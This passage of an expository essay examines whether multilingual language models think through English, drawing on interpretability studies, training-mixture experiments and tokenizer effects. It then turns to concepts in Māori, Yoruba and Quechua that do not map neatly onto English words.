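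Up to half of these features were the same across languages. In Llama-3, deleting every feature that appeared on the lists of at least two languages lowered the classifiers' average performance to 61 percent, close to guessing. Deleting only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it almost as far, to 64 percent. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. English rarely marks gender beyond words such as "he" and "she", so it's hard to see how translation into English would produce that feature.

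The shared features also affect what the model writes. Brinkmann and colleagues tested this with English, French, German and Turkish. When they turned up a single feature during translation, the model often switched from present to past tense or from a masculine to a feminine form, and seldom changed other grammatical categories. As in the experiments on Claude, they usually had to push features beyond the range seen in ordinary text. They also had to tune the strength for each category and language, and some translations were nonsense.

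Brinkmann and colleagues add that the shared categories are probably still biased towards how English expresses them. Their method could hide such a bias, because they trained their sparse autoencoders on mostly English text. They checked that the autoencoders could also reconstruct latents from other languages, but a distinction that matters in Finnish and never in English is still less likely to get its own feature.

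In *The Same but Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared English and Chinese on two tasks, one that works alike in both languages and one that needs a piece of grammar in only one of them. In the first, the model completes a text such as "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They tracked which attention heads the model used. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from one position to another. In BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, the correlation between the heads used for English and for Chinese was 0.72, compared with 0.48 between this task and an unrelated one, both in English.

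The second task was the past tense, which English marks on the verb ("walk", "walked") and Chinese doesn't. Qwen2-0.5B used the same heads in both languages to find the right verb, but it also had heads that favoured past-tense forms and were active mainly in English. When the researchers removed part of the processing in the last few layers, the share of prompts where the model ranked the right English verb first fell from 58 to 18 percent. In Chinese, it fell only from 25 to 24 percent. So the model uses many of the same parts for both languages, with separate parts for grammar that only one of them needs.

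Zhang and colleagues also found nearly the same circuit for the "Susan and Mary" task in two models trained separately, one on English and one on Chinese. Circuits for two languages can therefore match because the task has one good solution, so a matching circuit alone is weaker evidence of a shared space than it seems. A single multilingual model using the same heads for both languages is better evidence.

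### Word order, translation and the wrong language

Translation between languages with different word orders is a sharper test of whether a model composes an English sentence and then converts it. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) examined Llama-3-8B, Aya Expanse 8B and mGPT, a small model trained on a balanced mix of languages. In one example, the target prompt is for translating "I saw the green car" into French, where the noun comes before the adjective, and the source prompt is for translating "I saw the red chair" into Dutch, where the adjective comes first. Both prompts stop just before the noun phrase. Without patching, Llama-3 continues with *voiture* ("car"). From layer 14, patching makes it write *verte*, French for "green". From layer 17 it writes *groene*, Dutch for "green", and from layer 19 *rode*, Dutch for "red".

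So word order comes first, then the language, then the content. The same sequence appeared in eight of nine combinations of model and sentence type. But the separate effect on word order is small. At its peak, patching raised the probability of the reordered word by 0.10 or less on average, and by almost nothing in mGPT.

In the same experiments, the logit lens showed that when Llama-3 translates the German for "I saw the red apple" into French, its middle layers favour the English word "apple" over "red", because French puts the noun first. When it translates from French into German, they favour "red". If the model had first put together an English sentence, "red" would have come first both times. The words nearest to the latents are English, but they follow the word order of the target language. This is strong evidence against translation through whole English sentences, though the model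 could still be looking up an English word for each item separately. In mGPT, the lens showed no English at all, yet the model still determined word order, language and content in the same sequence, so translation evidently doesn't require going through English.

*Language Defaults Before Content* gives English a larger role. The researchers took sentences that Gemma 3 4B translates well in one direction and badly in another, and copied latents from the good runs into the bad ones. As a control, they sometimes used a latent from a good translation of a different sentence. When the good run translated into English, copying its latent at layer 16 switched the output to English, whichever sentence the latent came from. Using a latent from the same sentence began to help only at layer 17. A four-option reading test showed the same boundary. Copying the latent from the same question in a language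 the model could handle gave 22 percent accuracy at layer 16 and 71 percent at layer 17, while a latent from a different question left accuracy at chance. The choice of a specific non-English language was settled only at layer 24. The order was the same in Qwen3.5 and Llama-3.1.

These sequences differ. Dumas and colleagues found that the model determines the output language before the concept, whereas in Gemma a non-English target language comes well after the content. Dumas and colleagues also mention parallel work on recalling facts that found the reverse of their order. The studies used different models and tasks, with one using single words after five worked examples and another using full sentences, so it would be unwise to rely on any fixed order. But in all these studies, language and content could be changed separately.

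Ordinary use shows the same split. In *LinguaMap*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-3-32B exam questions in six languages. When the instructions were in the same language as the question, the model answered 52 percent correctly, and 45 percent of its responses were in the right language. When the instructions were in English, accuracy rose to 61 percent, but only 8 percent of responses were in the right language. Retraining only the last layers, which hold 3 to 5 percent of the parameters, raised that share above 98 percent without reducing accuracy. Since changing only the last layers can correct the output language, the earlier layers must work out most of the answer in a form that several languages can use. That form could still be biased towards English. The logit lens showed an English bias in Qwen's middle layers but none in BLOOM-7.1B, although BLOOM did far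 worse on the questions.

Models sometimes change language mid-answer without being asked, which researchers call unintended code-switching. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) tracked a feature for Chinese in five models and found that it grows stronger over the tokens before an unwanted switch into Chinese. Subtracting the feature just before the switch made switches rarer, while subtracting an unrelated language's feature had almost no effect. *SASFT*, a training method that keeps such features at normal levels, cut unwanted switches by more than half compared with ordinary training. *Latent Mechanisms of Code-Switching in Large Language Models* reports changing the output language of two small models by intervening on the features that control it.

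*How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* proposes instead that one process maintains the intended language, another represents the meaning, and the model switches languages when the second overwhelms the first. The two accounts may be compatible, since a Chinese feature could surge because the control on it has weakened. Either way, the model can leave the intended language and still continue what it was saying. The switches into Chinese also show that English isn't the only language a model falls back on.

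### English-centred or shared?

The best argument for an English-centred space is that English repeatedly differs from other languages in ways it would not if the space were perfectly neutral. The lens shows English words between French and Chinese ones, Schut and colleagues got the best results with steering vectors made from English text, and Claude has a shorter route to English words.

The best argument for a shared space is that much of a model's multilingual processing works without English. Other languages share features for gender that are hardly used in English, representations of a sentence take on French word order before the words become French, and mGPT translates with no visible English stage. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) also found that models trained on different mixtures of languages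 had nearly identical representations across those languages.

Much of the evidence fits both views. Averaged latents would work whether the space is English or shared, and so would the swaps in Claude, because the replacement features came from English. Late control of the output language doesn't distinguish the two views either, because a model that worked entirely in English would also have to choose its output language at the end.

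Part of the dispute can be resolved by distinguishing two possible sources of the bias towards English. The concepts themselves could be English, so that the model's concept of a river matches an English speaker's, or the later layers could turn shared concepts into English more easily than into any other language. Anthropic's findings suggest that the bias is in the later layers. The success of English steering vectors may suggest that it is in the concepts, but models have seen far more English, so vectors made from English text may simply be less noisy.

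Studies of features could also miss a real lean toward English. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, the early switch to English behaved like a single direction in the latents, but no set of features from the sparse autoencoders could reproduce it. The features a study finds might therefore look multilingual even though the same layers also carry an English signal.

The strong claim that the model finds an English word and translates it at the end now looks unlikely to hold in general. A concept space that is shared across languages but easier to decode into English explains more of the results. It is still unclear how far the concepts in that space are themselves English, and these experiments are badly suited to finding out.

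### Words with no equivalent

Nearly all the test words have ready equivalents in the other languages. Dumas and colleagues used 200 "picturable" words, and the noun lists in *Separating Syntax from Language*, which include "ant", "bell" and "umbrella", come from the same source. Körner and colleagues used a broader vocabulary, but every word had a human translation in all the languages they studied. "Small" and "hot" have everyday counterparts in French and Chinese. If languages agree closely about what counts as an umbrella, we would expect the same results whether the model uses an English concept or a shared one.

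The interesting cases are lexical gaps, which *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) defines as concepts with no single-word equivalent in the target language, even if speakers can express them with several words. These gaps are common. One resource described in *Recognized but Not Produced* (2026) covers 198 kinship concepts in 699 languages and records 37,370 gaps. Resources built around English can merge kinship terms that other languages distinguish by age, gender or line of descent. Dumas and colleagues say they did not study words like the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature.

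The usual form of patching would be poorly suited to such words, because researchers count it as a success when the model outputs the equivalent word. If they copy the latent for *fleuve* into a prompt that asks for an English word, the model will probably output "river" whether or not the latent still carries the French distinction. The definition test would tell us more. Researchers could patch the latent for *fleuve* into a prompt that asks for an English definition, do the same with *rivière*, and check whether only the first definition mentions the sea.

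## Does the lean towards English come from the training data?

If models lean towards English because most of their training text is English, a model trained mostly on Chinese should lean towards Chinese. Comparisons between models suggest that this is broadly what happens, and that a shared space would form even without English.

### A model with a Chinese centre

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, compared two English-dominant models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, with the Chinese-dominant Baichuan-2 and with BLOOM, which has no dominant language. The hypothesis is named after a "hub" in the brain that some neuroscientists think combines information from separate regions for sight, sound and other senses. In a language model, the hub would be the shared space.

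They first checked that all four models have one. The cosine between two latents is hard to interpret by itself, because unrelated sentences can also have a high cosine. So Wu and colleagues compared each sentence $a$ with its translation $b$ and with an unrelated sentence $c$ in the same language as $b$. If the model has a shared space, then

$$\cos(h_a, h_b) > \cos(h_a, h_c)$$

where $h$ is the latent at the end of each sentence. If the first cosine were 0.80 and the second 0.75, only the difference of 0.05 would count as evidence. Across 5,260 professionally translated English–Chinese pairs, translations had more similar latents than unrelated sentences did in all four models, most clearly in the middle layers.

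Wu and colleagues then used the logit lens to see which language those layers lie closest to. They ran Llama-3 on 1,000 openings from Chinese Wikipedia. Between layers 17 and 31 of 32, the lens gave the English translation of the next token a higher probability than the Chinese token. With English text, Baichuan-2's middle layers were instead closest to Chinese, and only its last layers were closest to English. If something special about English, such as its simple word forms, made it the centre, it should have been the centre of Baichuan-2 as well.

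BLOOM showed no clear language in its middle layers, where the closest tokens were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning. Since BLOOM passed the translation test, it apparently has a shared space that the lens can't decode into words. But Belrose and colleagues found that the lens works badly on BLOOM in general, so the absence of English there is weaker evidence than it seems.

The same study found English words even where no human language was involved. After a comma in a list of values in Python code, Llama-2's middle layers were closer to "and" than to the next item in the list, although a comma in a program hardly expresses an English speaker's concept.

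### Models that learned from Japanese

Developers who want a model for their own language often continue training an English-centred one. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared one such model, Swallow, with the Llama-2 model it started from and with LLM-jp, which was trained on English and Japanese equally from the beginning. All three have 13 billion parameters.

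| Model | Training text | Middle layers when the answer is Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 2 trillion tokens, 89.7% English and 0.1% Japanese | English |
| Swallow | Llama-2's, then 100 billion tokens, 90% Japanese and 10% English | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | 300 billion tokens, half English and half Japanese | mostly Japanese |

Swallow was trained on about 1.8 trillion tokens of English and 92 billion of Japanese, so Japanese made up only about 4 percent of its total training text. That was enough for Japanese words to appear in its middle layers. A small share may be sufficient, or the most recent training text may have more influence.

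Zhong and colleagues also tested French and Chinese, which made up little or none of the training text that Swallow's and LLM-jp's developers had chosen. In LLM-jp, the middle layers favoured English when the answer was in French and Japanese when it was in Chinese. Apparently, a model can favour either of two languages internally, depending partly on the output language. However, Japanese and Chinese share many characters, so some of the preference for Japanese may come from spelling. In one of the study's examples, the words for "principle" (原則 in Japanese, 原则 in Chinese) begin with the same character.

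The models also differ in vocabulary size, with 32,000 tokens in Llama-2, 43,176 in Swallow and 96,867 in LLM-jp. Many Japanese characters have no token of their own in Llama-2, so the lens can show Japanese more easily in the other two models, regardless of what their latents represent. Zhong and colleagues partly corrected for this by multiplying the probabilities of a word's successive tokens, but a word split into several tokens still has more chances to get a low score.

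Their most suggestive example is a question, asked in Japanese, about which month the school year starts in Japan (April). Llama-2's middle layers favoured "nine" or "September", when American schools usually start, and April appeared only in the later layers. The character for nine appeared in one layer of Swallow and in none of LLM-jp. This is only one question, and it concerns a fact about schools, not the concept of a school year, which Japanese and American speakers share. Still, the lean towards English may bring in assumptions from English text as well as English words.

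Training on more languages weakens the lean towards English without necessarily removing it. Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, compared a small version of Aya-23 with Llama-3.1, whose training text was only about 8 percent non-English, and with a version of Llama-2 that had further training in Chinese. When the models translated from English into Chinese, English dominated most layers of Llama-3.1, and Chinese dominated most layers of the Chinese-trained model. In Aya-23, several languages had noticeable probabilities between layers 20 and 27, including Japanese, which was neither the input nor the output, though English was still the strongest. Some English is expected when the input is English, but across all 54 translation tasks the output language affected the readings more than the input language did. Aya-23's developers describe its training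 text as balanced but have not published the mixture, so outsiders cannot tell how much English in the training text would explain the result.

The kind of training text may matter as well as the amount. *OpenSeal* (2026) describes a model trained only on parallel text, in which sentences appear alongside their translations. When it filled in missing Chinese words, its middle layers leaned more towards English than those of a model trained on multilingual text. If most translated pairs include English, this training could strengthen the links between English and the other languages.

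Bayazit and colleagues found that models differed little in how far they leaned towards English before and after being trained to follow instructions. They had expected this stage to increase the lean, because its examples are often less multilingual than the earlier training text. The changes during the main phase of training were much larger.

### Changing only the mixture

Llama-3, Baichuan-2 and LLM-jp differ in much more than their languages. Harrasse and colleagues avoided this problem by training small models themselves. They trained four models, each with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 90, 70, 50 or 20 percent of the text, depending on the model, and the other languages shared the rest equally. They trained another model of the same design on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English.

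To find features in these models, Harrasse and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, the kind of tool Anthropic used to trace Claude's circuits. Each layer of a language model has a component called an MLP, which transforms the latent at each position separately. A transcoder is a second network that learns to reproduce the MLP's output from its input, using a large set of features of which only a few are active at a time. It therefore describes a step in the computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes what a latent contains. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature computed from the latent at layer 3 can contribute to the reproduced output of layer 3 and every later layer. Researchers can then follow one feature through the model instead of finding a near-copy of it at each layer. The reproduction is imperfect, and Harrasse and colleagues stopped training once it accounted for more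 than 70 percent of the variation in the original output.

They then scored each feature by how evenly it responds to the five languages. From a sample with equal amounts of each language, they took the sequences of text that activate the feature and calculated the share $p_l$ that are in language $l$. The score is the entropy of these shares, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l} p_l \log p_l$$

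Suppose a feature is active in 100 sequences. If 20 are in each language, every $p_l$ is 0.2 and the score is $-5 \times 0.2 \times \log 0.2 / \log 5 = 1$. If 50 are English and 50 French, the score is $\log 2 / \log 5$, or about 0.43. If 96 are French and each of the other languages has one, the score is about 0.14.

The average score, weighted by how often each feature is active, was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the end. It rose and fell in this way whatever the proportion of English in the training data, and in the model trained without English it peaked in layers 5 and 6. Harrasse and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama-3.2-1B. Smaller models with only four layers did not show this pattern, so it may require a certain depth.

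A model can therefore develop widely shared features even when neither English nor any other language dominates its training data. Harrasse and colleagues call this a property of the architecture, but their experiment doesn't establish that. Texts in different languages describe much the same world, so any network that learned to predict them might develop similar features.

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this second explanation in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*. They compared models that had each learned a single language, and confirmed that the non-English training text in their main analysis was at most 0.1 percent English. For each pair of models, they scored from 0 to 1 how consistently sentences that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. The average score over 36 language pairs was 0.78 when they matched sentences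 with their translations and 0.17 when they shuffled the matches. Related languages scored higher, with 0.82 for English and German compared with 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic.

Zhou and colleagues also found a rotation that maps an English model's latents onto those of a German model. When they copied a rotated latent from the English model into the German model as it completed a sentence about a capital city, the German model gave the English model's answer in most cases. The German model could hardly have learned to pivot through English, because its training data contained almost no English.

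### Whose distinctions does the shared space keep?

The entropy score measures which languages activate a feature, but not which meanings the feature groups together or separates. A feature that responds to digits would score close to 1, and so would one that responds to "river", *fleuve*, *rivière* and their equivalents in the other languages, whether or not the model distinguishes between the two French words elsewhere.

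Harrasse and colleagues describe one case where a model may preserve something specific to a language. In the model with 20 percent English, features connected the Arabic *qalb* ("heart") with an older sense of change or transformation, which they take as a sign that the model recovers deep historical relations between words. But Arabic normally leaves out short vowels, so "heart" and "to turn over" are written the same way, and the model may simply have learned that one spelling has two uses.

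The training mixture can affect the concepts themselves, at least in small models. In *Double Trouble*, adding a second language shifted English concepts even when the bilingual and English-only models were trained on the same amount of English, and even when they were trained on different English documents. On average, the shifts were largest in the middle layers. Different languages could push the same concept in opposite directions. But the researchers trained each bilingual model only once and did not test whether the shifts changed the models' output.

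Large models may behave differently, since they have more room both for shared features and for distinctions that only one language makes, but they still seem to lean towards English. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They found that the models' internal predictions develop in much the same way across languages and broadly match those for English.

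### Unequal access to the same space

Even if all languages share a space, a model may use it less well in some of them. In the model whose training text was 90 percent English, only 2.5 percent of the text was Arabic. When Harrasse and colleagues asked that model for the opposite of "men" in Arabic, it did not activate a group of features for men and women that was active in most other languages. The group did appear in Arabic when English made up 50 percent or less of the training text. Adding the missing features to the first model produced the right answer, although the researchers had to try a wide range of strengths to find one that worked.

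Körner and colleagues followed EuroLLM through 26 stages of training. The shared space appeared early, but how well each language connected to it depended on that language's share of the data. English made up half the text for most of the training, while Spanish and French had about 6 percent each and Estonian and Finnish about 1 percent. The model largely failed to translate words to or from Welsh and Swahili, which were not in its training data. Cantonese was also missing, but the model did fairly well with it, probably because it resembles Mandarin. Quechua, Yoruba and Māori have no close relative with nearly as much text as Mandarin.

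EuroLLM improved clearly in Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian during the last tenth of its training. Until then, most of its translated text had paired English with another language. In this last phase, the developers added text translated between many languages. Körner and colleagues think this helped, but the developers also cut the share of English and added more high-quality text at the same time.

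### How the tokenizer adds to the gap

A tokenizer can favor English even when it is built from equal amounts of text in each language. Harrasse and colleagues built one this way for all their models, and it still averaged 1.97 tokens per Arabic word and 1.53 per English word. The two languages differed more in how meaningful the tokens were. By the researchers' count, 89 percent of the Arabic tokens were meaningless fragments, compared with 58 percent of the English ones. For example, English "reading" becomes "read" and "ing", which both mean something, while the Arabic for "the radar" becomes *al-r*, *ad* and *ar*.

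The model then has to use its first few layers to reassemble Arabic words, which leaves fewer layers to process their meaning. The links from the fragments to the relevant features in later layers are also weaker. Arabic still reached the shared features in the middle layers, so the tokenizer seems to explain part of the model's poor performance in Arabic better than it explains any lean towards English.

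The tokenizer also affects how closely a model connects languages. *False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025) tested this with models trained on pairs of languages, varying how many tokens the two languages shared. Models with any overlap transferred what they had learned from one language to the other better than models with none, and tokens that mean the same in both languages helped most. A language with its own script shares few such tokens with other languages. *One Form to Transfer Them All* (2026) points out that fragmentation also raises computing costs, because a document split into more tokens takes more computing power to process. The extra tokens also use up more of the text a model can read at once.

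### Why developers keep training on English

Developers could change the mixture of languages in their training data, but Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, argue that common benchmarks give them little reason to. To estimate these mixtures, which few developers publish, they had each model write 100,000 texts without a prompt and counted how many were in each language. For Llama-2, whose true figures are public, this method ranked the languages in roughly the right order. The widely used open models all appeared to have learned from a much higher proportion of English than the web contains (about 40 percent in Common Crawl).

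They then compared models on two kinds of test in Japanese, one on mathematics and general knowledge and the other on Japanese culture. Sarashina2.2-3B, a small model with a lot of Japanese in its training text, got 60 percent on school mathematics, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is about ten times larger, got 76 percent. But on one set of questions about Japan, the small model got 52 percent and the large one 27 percent.

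Across all the models, scores on the first kind of test rose with the total amount of training, whatever the language, while scores on Japanese culture rose with the amount of training on Japanese. Scores varied a good deal around both trends, and Takase and Honda tested only Japanese. But if the trends hold, a developer can improve results on the common multilingual tests by training longer on mostly English text.

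Many of those tests are translations of English ones. MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, includes questions on American history and law. Questions first written in English are also unlikely to depend on a distinction that English doesn't make, so a model could score well on them in every language without learning any concept that English lacks.

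## Which concepts of Quechua, Yoruba and Māori do not match English ones?

A word in another language can fail to match English in three ways. English may have no single word for it, the word may cover a different range of cases than its English gloss, or it may allow inferences that the gloss does not. Only the second and third are conceptual differences. People often cite missing words as proof of a different way of thinking, but English speakers can express the German word *Waldeinsamkeit* in several words.

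### Brothers and sisters in Māori

The English word "brother" specifies only the sibling's sex. Māori has separate words for an elder sibling (*tuakana*) and a younger one (*teina*), but according to Te Ara, the encyclopedia of New Zealand, these apply only between siblings of the same sex. Brothers and sisters use other words for each other, regardless of who is older.

| | Brother | Sister |
|---|---|---|
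| Of a man | *tuakana* if older, *teina* if younger | *tuahine* |
| Of a woman | *tungāne* | *tuakana* if older, *teina* if younger |

The language site kupu.maori.nz, in its entry for *tungāne*, gives the sentence *He kaha tōku tungāne*, "My brother is strong". *Tungāne* means the brother of a woman, so a listener can infer from the Māori sentence, but not from the English one, that the speaker is female. A man can use the word too, as in *Ko te tungāne o Ngaire ia*, "He is Ngaire's brother".

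Translating *tuakana* into English can also require information that the word doesn't give. Someone who reads *tōku tuakana* ("my *tuakana*") in an anonymous letter learns that the sibling is older than the writer and of the same sex, but not whether to translate the word as "brother" or "sister". To translate a man's "my brother" into Māori, a translator must know which of them is older. According to kupu.maori.nz, a man also uses *tuakana* and *teina* for his male cousins, so he and his *tuakana* don't necessarily share a parent.

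These terms divide relatives differently from English ones, but English speakers can follow them easily because they already have the ideas of age and sex. People may also infer different things from the terms. New Zealand schools and universities use *tuakana–teina* for buddy schemes and mentoring, and among older Māori the pair can indicate experience instead of age. These uses make most sense if people already expect a *tuakana* to guide a *teina*. English speakers have a little of this expectation about a "big brother", but hardly any about a "brother".

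Te Ara calls its chart of family terms a *whakapapa* and translates the word as "genealogy". The translation works well for a chart with the senior generation at the top and the eldest child on the left. It works less well where a *whakapapa* makes a river someone's kin, because "genealogy" doesn't suggest duties towards a river. Translators switch between "authority", "prestige" and other words for *mana*, which suggests that no English word has the same range of meaning, though it doesn't show what the range of the Māori word is.

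### Knowing and believing in Yoruba

Dictionaries translate the Yoruba verb *mọ̀* as "know" and *gbàgbọ́* as "believe". The philosophers Barry Hallen and J. Olubi Sodipo came to think that both translations are misleading. Their project began in 1970 and relied on interviews in Nigeria's Ekiti region with about a dozen *oníṣègùn*, traditional healers with a reputation for wisdom.

On their account, people have *ìmọ̀* (the noun from *mọ̀*) only of what they have witnessed themselves, usually by sight, and understood. Everything they learn from others is *ìgbàgbọ́*, including what they learn at school, from books and from oral tradition. *Gbàgbọ́* combines *gbà*, "accept", and *gbọ́*, "hear". Hallen paraphrases the noun as understanding second-hand information and deciding to accept it as possibly true.

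In his example, two friends disagree about what car a third friend drives. They have *ìmọ̀* if they visit her and see the car, but only *ìgbàgbọ́* if they telephone and ask her, even though nobody is better placed to tell them. Most English speakers would say that the call is enough for them to know. Kalumba (2008), in *Four Problems with Barry Hallen's Analytic Experiments in African Philosophy*, adds that the average American knows that George Washington was the first president but, by this standard, cannot *mọ̀* it.

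The two pairs of words therefore allow different inferences. An English speaker who hears "she knows the bridge is closed" can infer that the bridge is closed but not how she found out. A Yoruba speaker who hears *mọ̀* can also infer that she saw that it was closed, if Hallen and Sodipo are right. "She believes the bridge is closed" suggests some doubt and does not indicate her source, while *gbàgbọ́* implies that someone told her.

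In the usual philosophical analysis of the English words, knowledge includes belief, so nobody can know something without believing it. On Hallen and Sodipo's account, however, *ìmọ̀* and *ìgbàgbọ́* exclude each other. The traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief would then make no sense with the Yoruba words, because it would require someone to have second-hand, possibly true information about something they had already seen for themselves.

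Balogun and Ajiboro (2024), in *Obscuring Our Sense of Morality*, write that virtually everyone who has considered Hallen and Sodipo's distinction seems to have criticised it. Some critics say that Hallen and Sodipo tie *ìmọ̀* to eyesight because they read the verb *rí*, "see", too literally. The philosopher Oke argues that ordinary Yoruba usage probably has no such division between knowing and believing. Critics also ask why healers should be authorities on the language, since knowing medicine does not give them a better command of Yoruba verbs. Janvid (2021), in *Testimony in African epistemology revisited*, objects that the account leaves too little room for learning from other people.

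The most damaging evidence comes from the healers' own quoted answers, where Kalumba, who doesn't speak Yoruba, found them using *mọ̀* for things nobody had seen. They say that a person can *mọ̀*, by looking inward, that he is someone's enemy, and that people with unusual powers can *mọ̀* what is happening on the other side of town. They also say that neighbours *mọ̀* your character, which the neighbours infer from the behaviour they see. Hallen had not published his interview questions, so readers couldn't check how far the questions shaped the answers.

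Balogun and Ajiboro mention proverbs that fit Hallen's view, such as *ìròyìn ò tó àfojúbà*, which ranks witnessing an event above hearing a report of it. But a proverb that values first-hand evidence doesn't show that the everyday verb applies only to what people have witnessed. English speakers say "seeing is believing" and still claim to know about Washington.

The strict claim that *mọ̀* never applies to anything known second-hand looks doubtful, but *mọ̀* may still suggest personal acquaintance more strongly than "know" does. Researchers would need to establish which distinction Yoruba speakers make before testing whether a language model preserves it.

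### Saying how you know in Quechua

Quechua marks a distinction of this kind in its grammar. In *Semantics and Pragmatics of Evidentials in Cuzco Quechua*, Faller (2002) studied three endings, which linguists call evidentials, that indicate a speaker's grounds for a statement. She worked mainly with three speakers in the Peruvian city of Cuzco.

| Sentence | The speaker's grounds | What the speaker does |
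|---|---|---|
| *Parashanmi* | sees the rain | asserts that it is raining |
| *Parashansi* | heard it from someone | passes on the claim that it is raining |
| *Parashanchá* | is conjecturing | asserts that it may be raining |

"It is raining" does not express the difference between these sentences. "I see that it is raining" doesn't work either, because it is mainly a statement about seeing, so "I don't see that it is raining" denies the seeing. Negation never affects the Quechua ending in this way. A negated sentence with *-mi* is a first-hand report that it is not raining.

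The hearsay ending *-si* is further from English. "They say it is raining" asserts that people say so, and it would be false if nobody had. Faller argues that a speaker who uses *-si* asserts neither that it is raining nor that people say so. The speaker only presents the claim, and Faller treats presenting as a speech act in its own right. So someone who says *Parashansi* when it isn't raining hasn't made a false assertion, unlike someone who says "It is raining." If a translation leaves out the ending, readers may infer that the speaker vouches for the claim.

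Listeners who hear *-si* can also draw the weaker conclusion that the speaker was not in a position to use *-mi*. *-si* doesn't suggest that the speaker was unable to use *-chá*, because neither hearsay (*-si*) nor conjecture (*-chá*) is stronger ground than the other, according to Faller.

The label "first-hand" is a simplification. Faller describes what *-mi* indicates as "best possible grounds", and studies of natural speech in other varieties have since found uses of *-mi* that the source of information doesn't explain. Quechua is a group of related varieties spoken from Colombia to Argentina, and the endings differ among them. Bendezú-Araujo (2023), who worked mostly with speakers from Huari province in Peru, describes a similar set of endings, *-mi*, *-shi* and *-chi*.

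English speakers also have the concept of hearsay and can express it with "apparently" or "I hear", while Quechua speakers can leave the endings out. Quechua is not unusual, since Turkish speakers mark two kinds of source for past events, and speakers of Tuyuca, an Amazonian language, choose among five evidentials. The concept of rain is the same in all three Quechua sentences, but a listener may infer different things from each sentence as a whole. The evidence for this difference is better than for *mọ̀*, because everyone can see the endings and linguists disagree mainly about how to analyse them.

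Quechua is also often said to place the past in front of the speaker, though anthropologists disagree about which way time runs in the language. Owen (2020) gives the usual explanation that people know the past and so can see it, while the future is out of sight. The word *ñawpa* appears in phrases for both "old times" and "go ahead", and a word for "future" contains a root that means "hide". But Owen also records a phrase that uses *ñawpa* for a future event. English "before" has both senses too, as in "the day before" and "she stood before the judge", and people don't conclude from this that English speakers face the past. Earlier events may come in front of later ones, like people in a queue, rather than in front of the speaker.

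Aymara, another Andean language, is a better-documented case of speakers describing the past as in front of them. This metaphor alone would not be a conceptual difference. Translating the Aymara expression as "long ago" loses the spatial image, but the same events count as past, and it is hard to name anything an Aymara speaker could infer about them that an English speaker could not.

### Universal concepts or learned ones?

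Examples like these contribute to an old dispute about how concepts relate to language, which Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) describe in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*. Universalists hold that people acquire basic concepts independently of any language and that words name those concepts. Relativists, following the American linguist Benjamin Whorf, hold that people learn many of their categories by learning a language.

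Universalists and relativists disagree about how closely everyday words such as "river", "dog" and "sad" match across languages. Universalists predict that they will match closely, especially the concrete ones, and that any differences will be random. Relativists predict that even concrete words will differ, and that the differences will follow culture and history. Both sides expect some languages to have no word for "kangaroo", "fjord" or "sabbath", so missing words can't settle the disagreement.

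Both universalists and relativists can account for the Māori sibling terms. A universalist can say that everyone has the concepts of parent, sex and age, and that Māori and English speakers combine them differently. A relativist can reply that nobody is born grouping a man's elder brother with a woman's elder sister, as the Māori term does.

Some philosophers see much deeper differences between languages than those in sibling terms. In *Language and the African Philosophical Traditions*, Abímbọ́lá argues that languages have different rules for picking out things in the world. English speakers, he says, identify a thing by its place in space and time, while Yoruba speakers identify it by features it shares with others of its sort. He would therefore translate *omi ni ó jẹ́* as "watermatter manifests" rather than "It is water", which he considers misleading. He concludes that philosophy written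 mainly in European languages will have mainly European concepts.

An unfamiliar translation is not enough to show that Yoruba speakers have a different concept. English speakers don't count water or money as separate objects either, and ask "how much?" instead of "how many?". His third example, *orí* ("head"), is more promising, because English speakers do count heads. But to show a conceptual difference, one would need a case where Yoruba and English speakers disagree about how many heads there are, or about whether a head is the same one as before.

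### A thousand meanings in 41 languages

Thompson and colleagues tested the rival predictions on 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages from ten families. They represented each word by a vector computed from Wikipedia in its own language, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. For each meaning, they took the 100 words nearest to it in one language and checked whether the translations of those words were near it to a similar degree in the other. The score is the average of the correlations in the two directions:

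$$a = \frac{1}{2}\left(r_{1 \to 2} + r_{2 \to 1}\right)$$

Here $r_{1 \to 2}$ starts from the neighbours in the first language and $r_{2 \to 1}$ from those in the second. Mismatches between the two languages' similarities lower the score. For example, "beautiful" has a similarity of 0.55 to "colourful" and 0.51 to "delicate", while French *beau* has similarities of only 0.22 to *multicolore* and 0.20 to *fin*.

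Numbers, units of time and close relatives matched best, with scores between 0.49 and 0.84. "Food" scored 0.42, "dog" 0.37, "sad" 0.32 and "water" 0.28, while "branch" and "feather" scored only 0.12. English compared with itself, using two different collections of text, averaged only 0.53, so the low scores suggest smaller differences than they first appear to. Concrete words matched no better than abstract ones, which universalists would not expect.

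Thompson and colleagues also compared societies on 92 traits unrelated to language, such as how people get their food and whom they marry. Words matched better between more similar societies, even after they accounted for geography and shared ancestry. Random error in the method could lower the scores, but it probably wouldn't produce this pattern.

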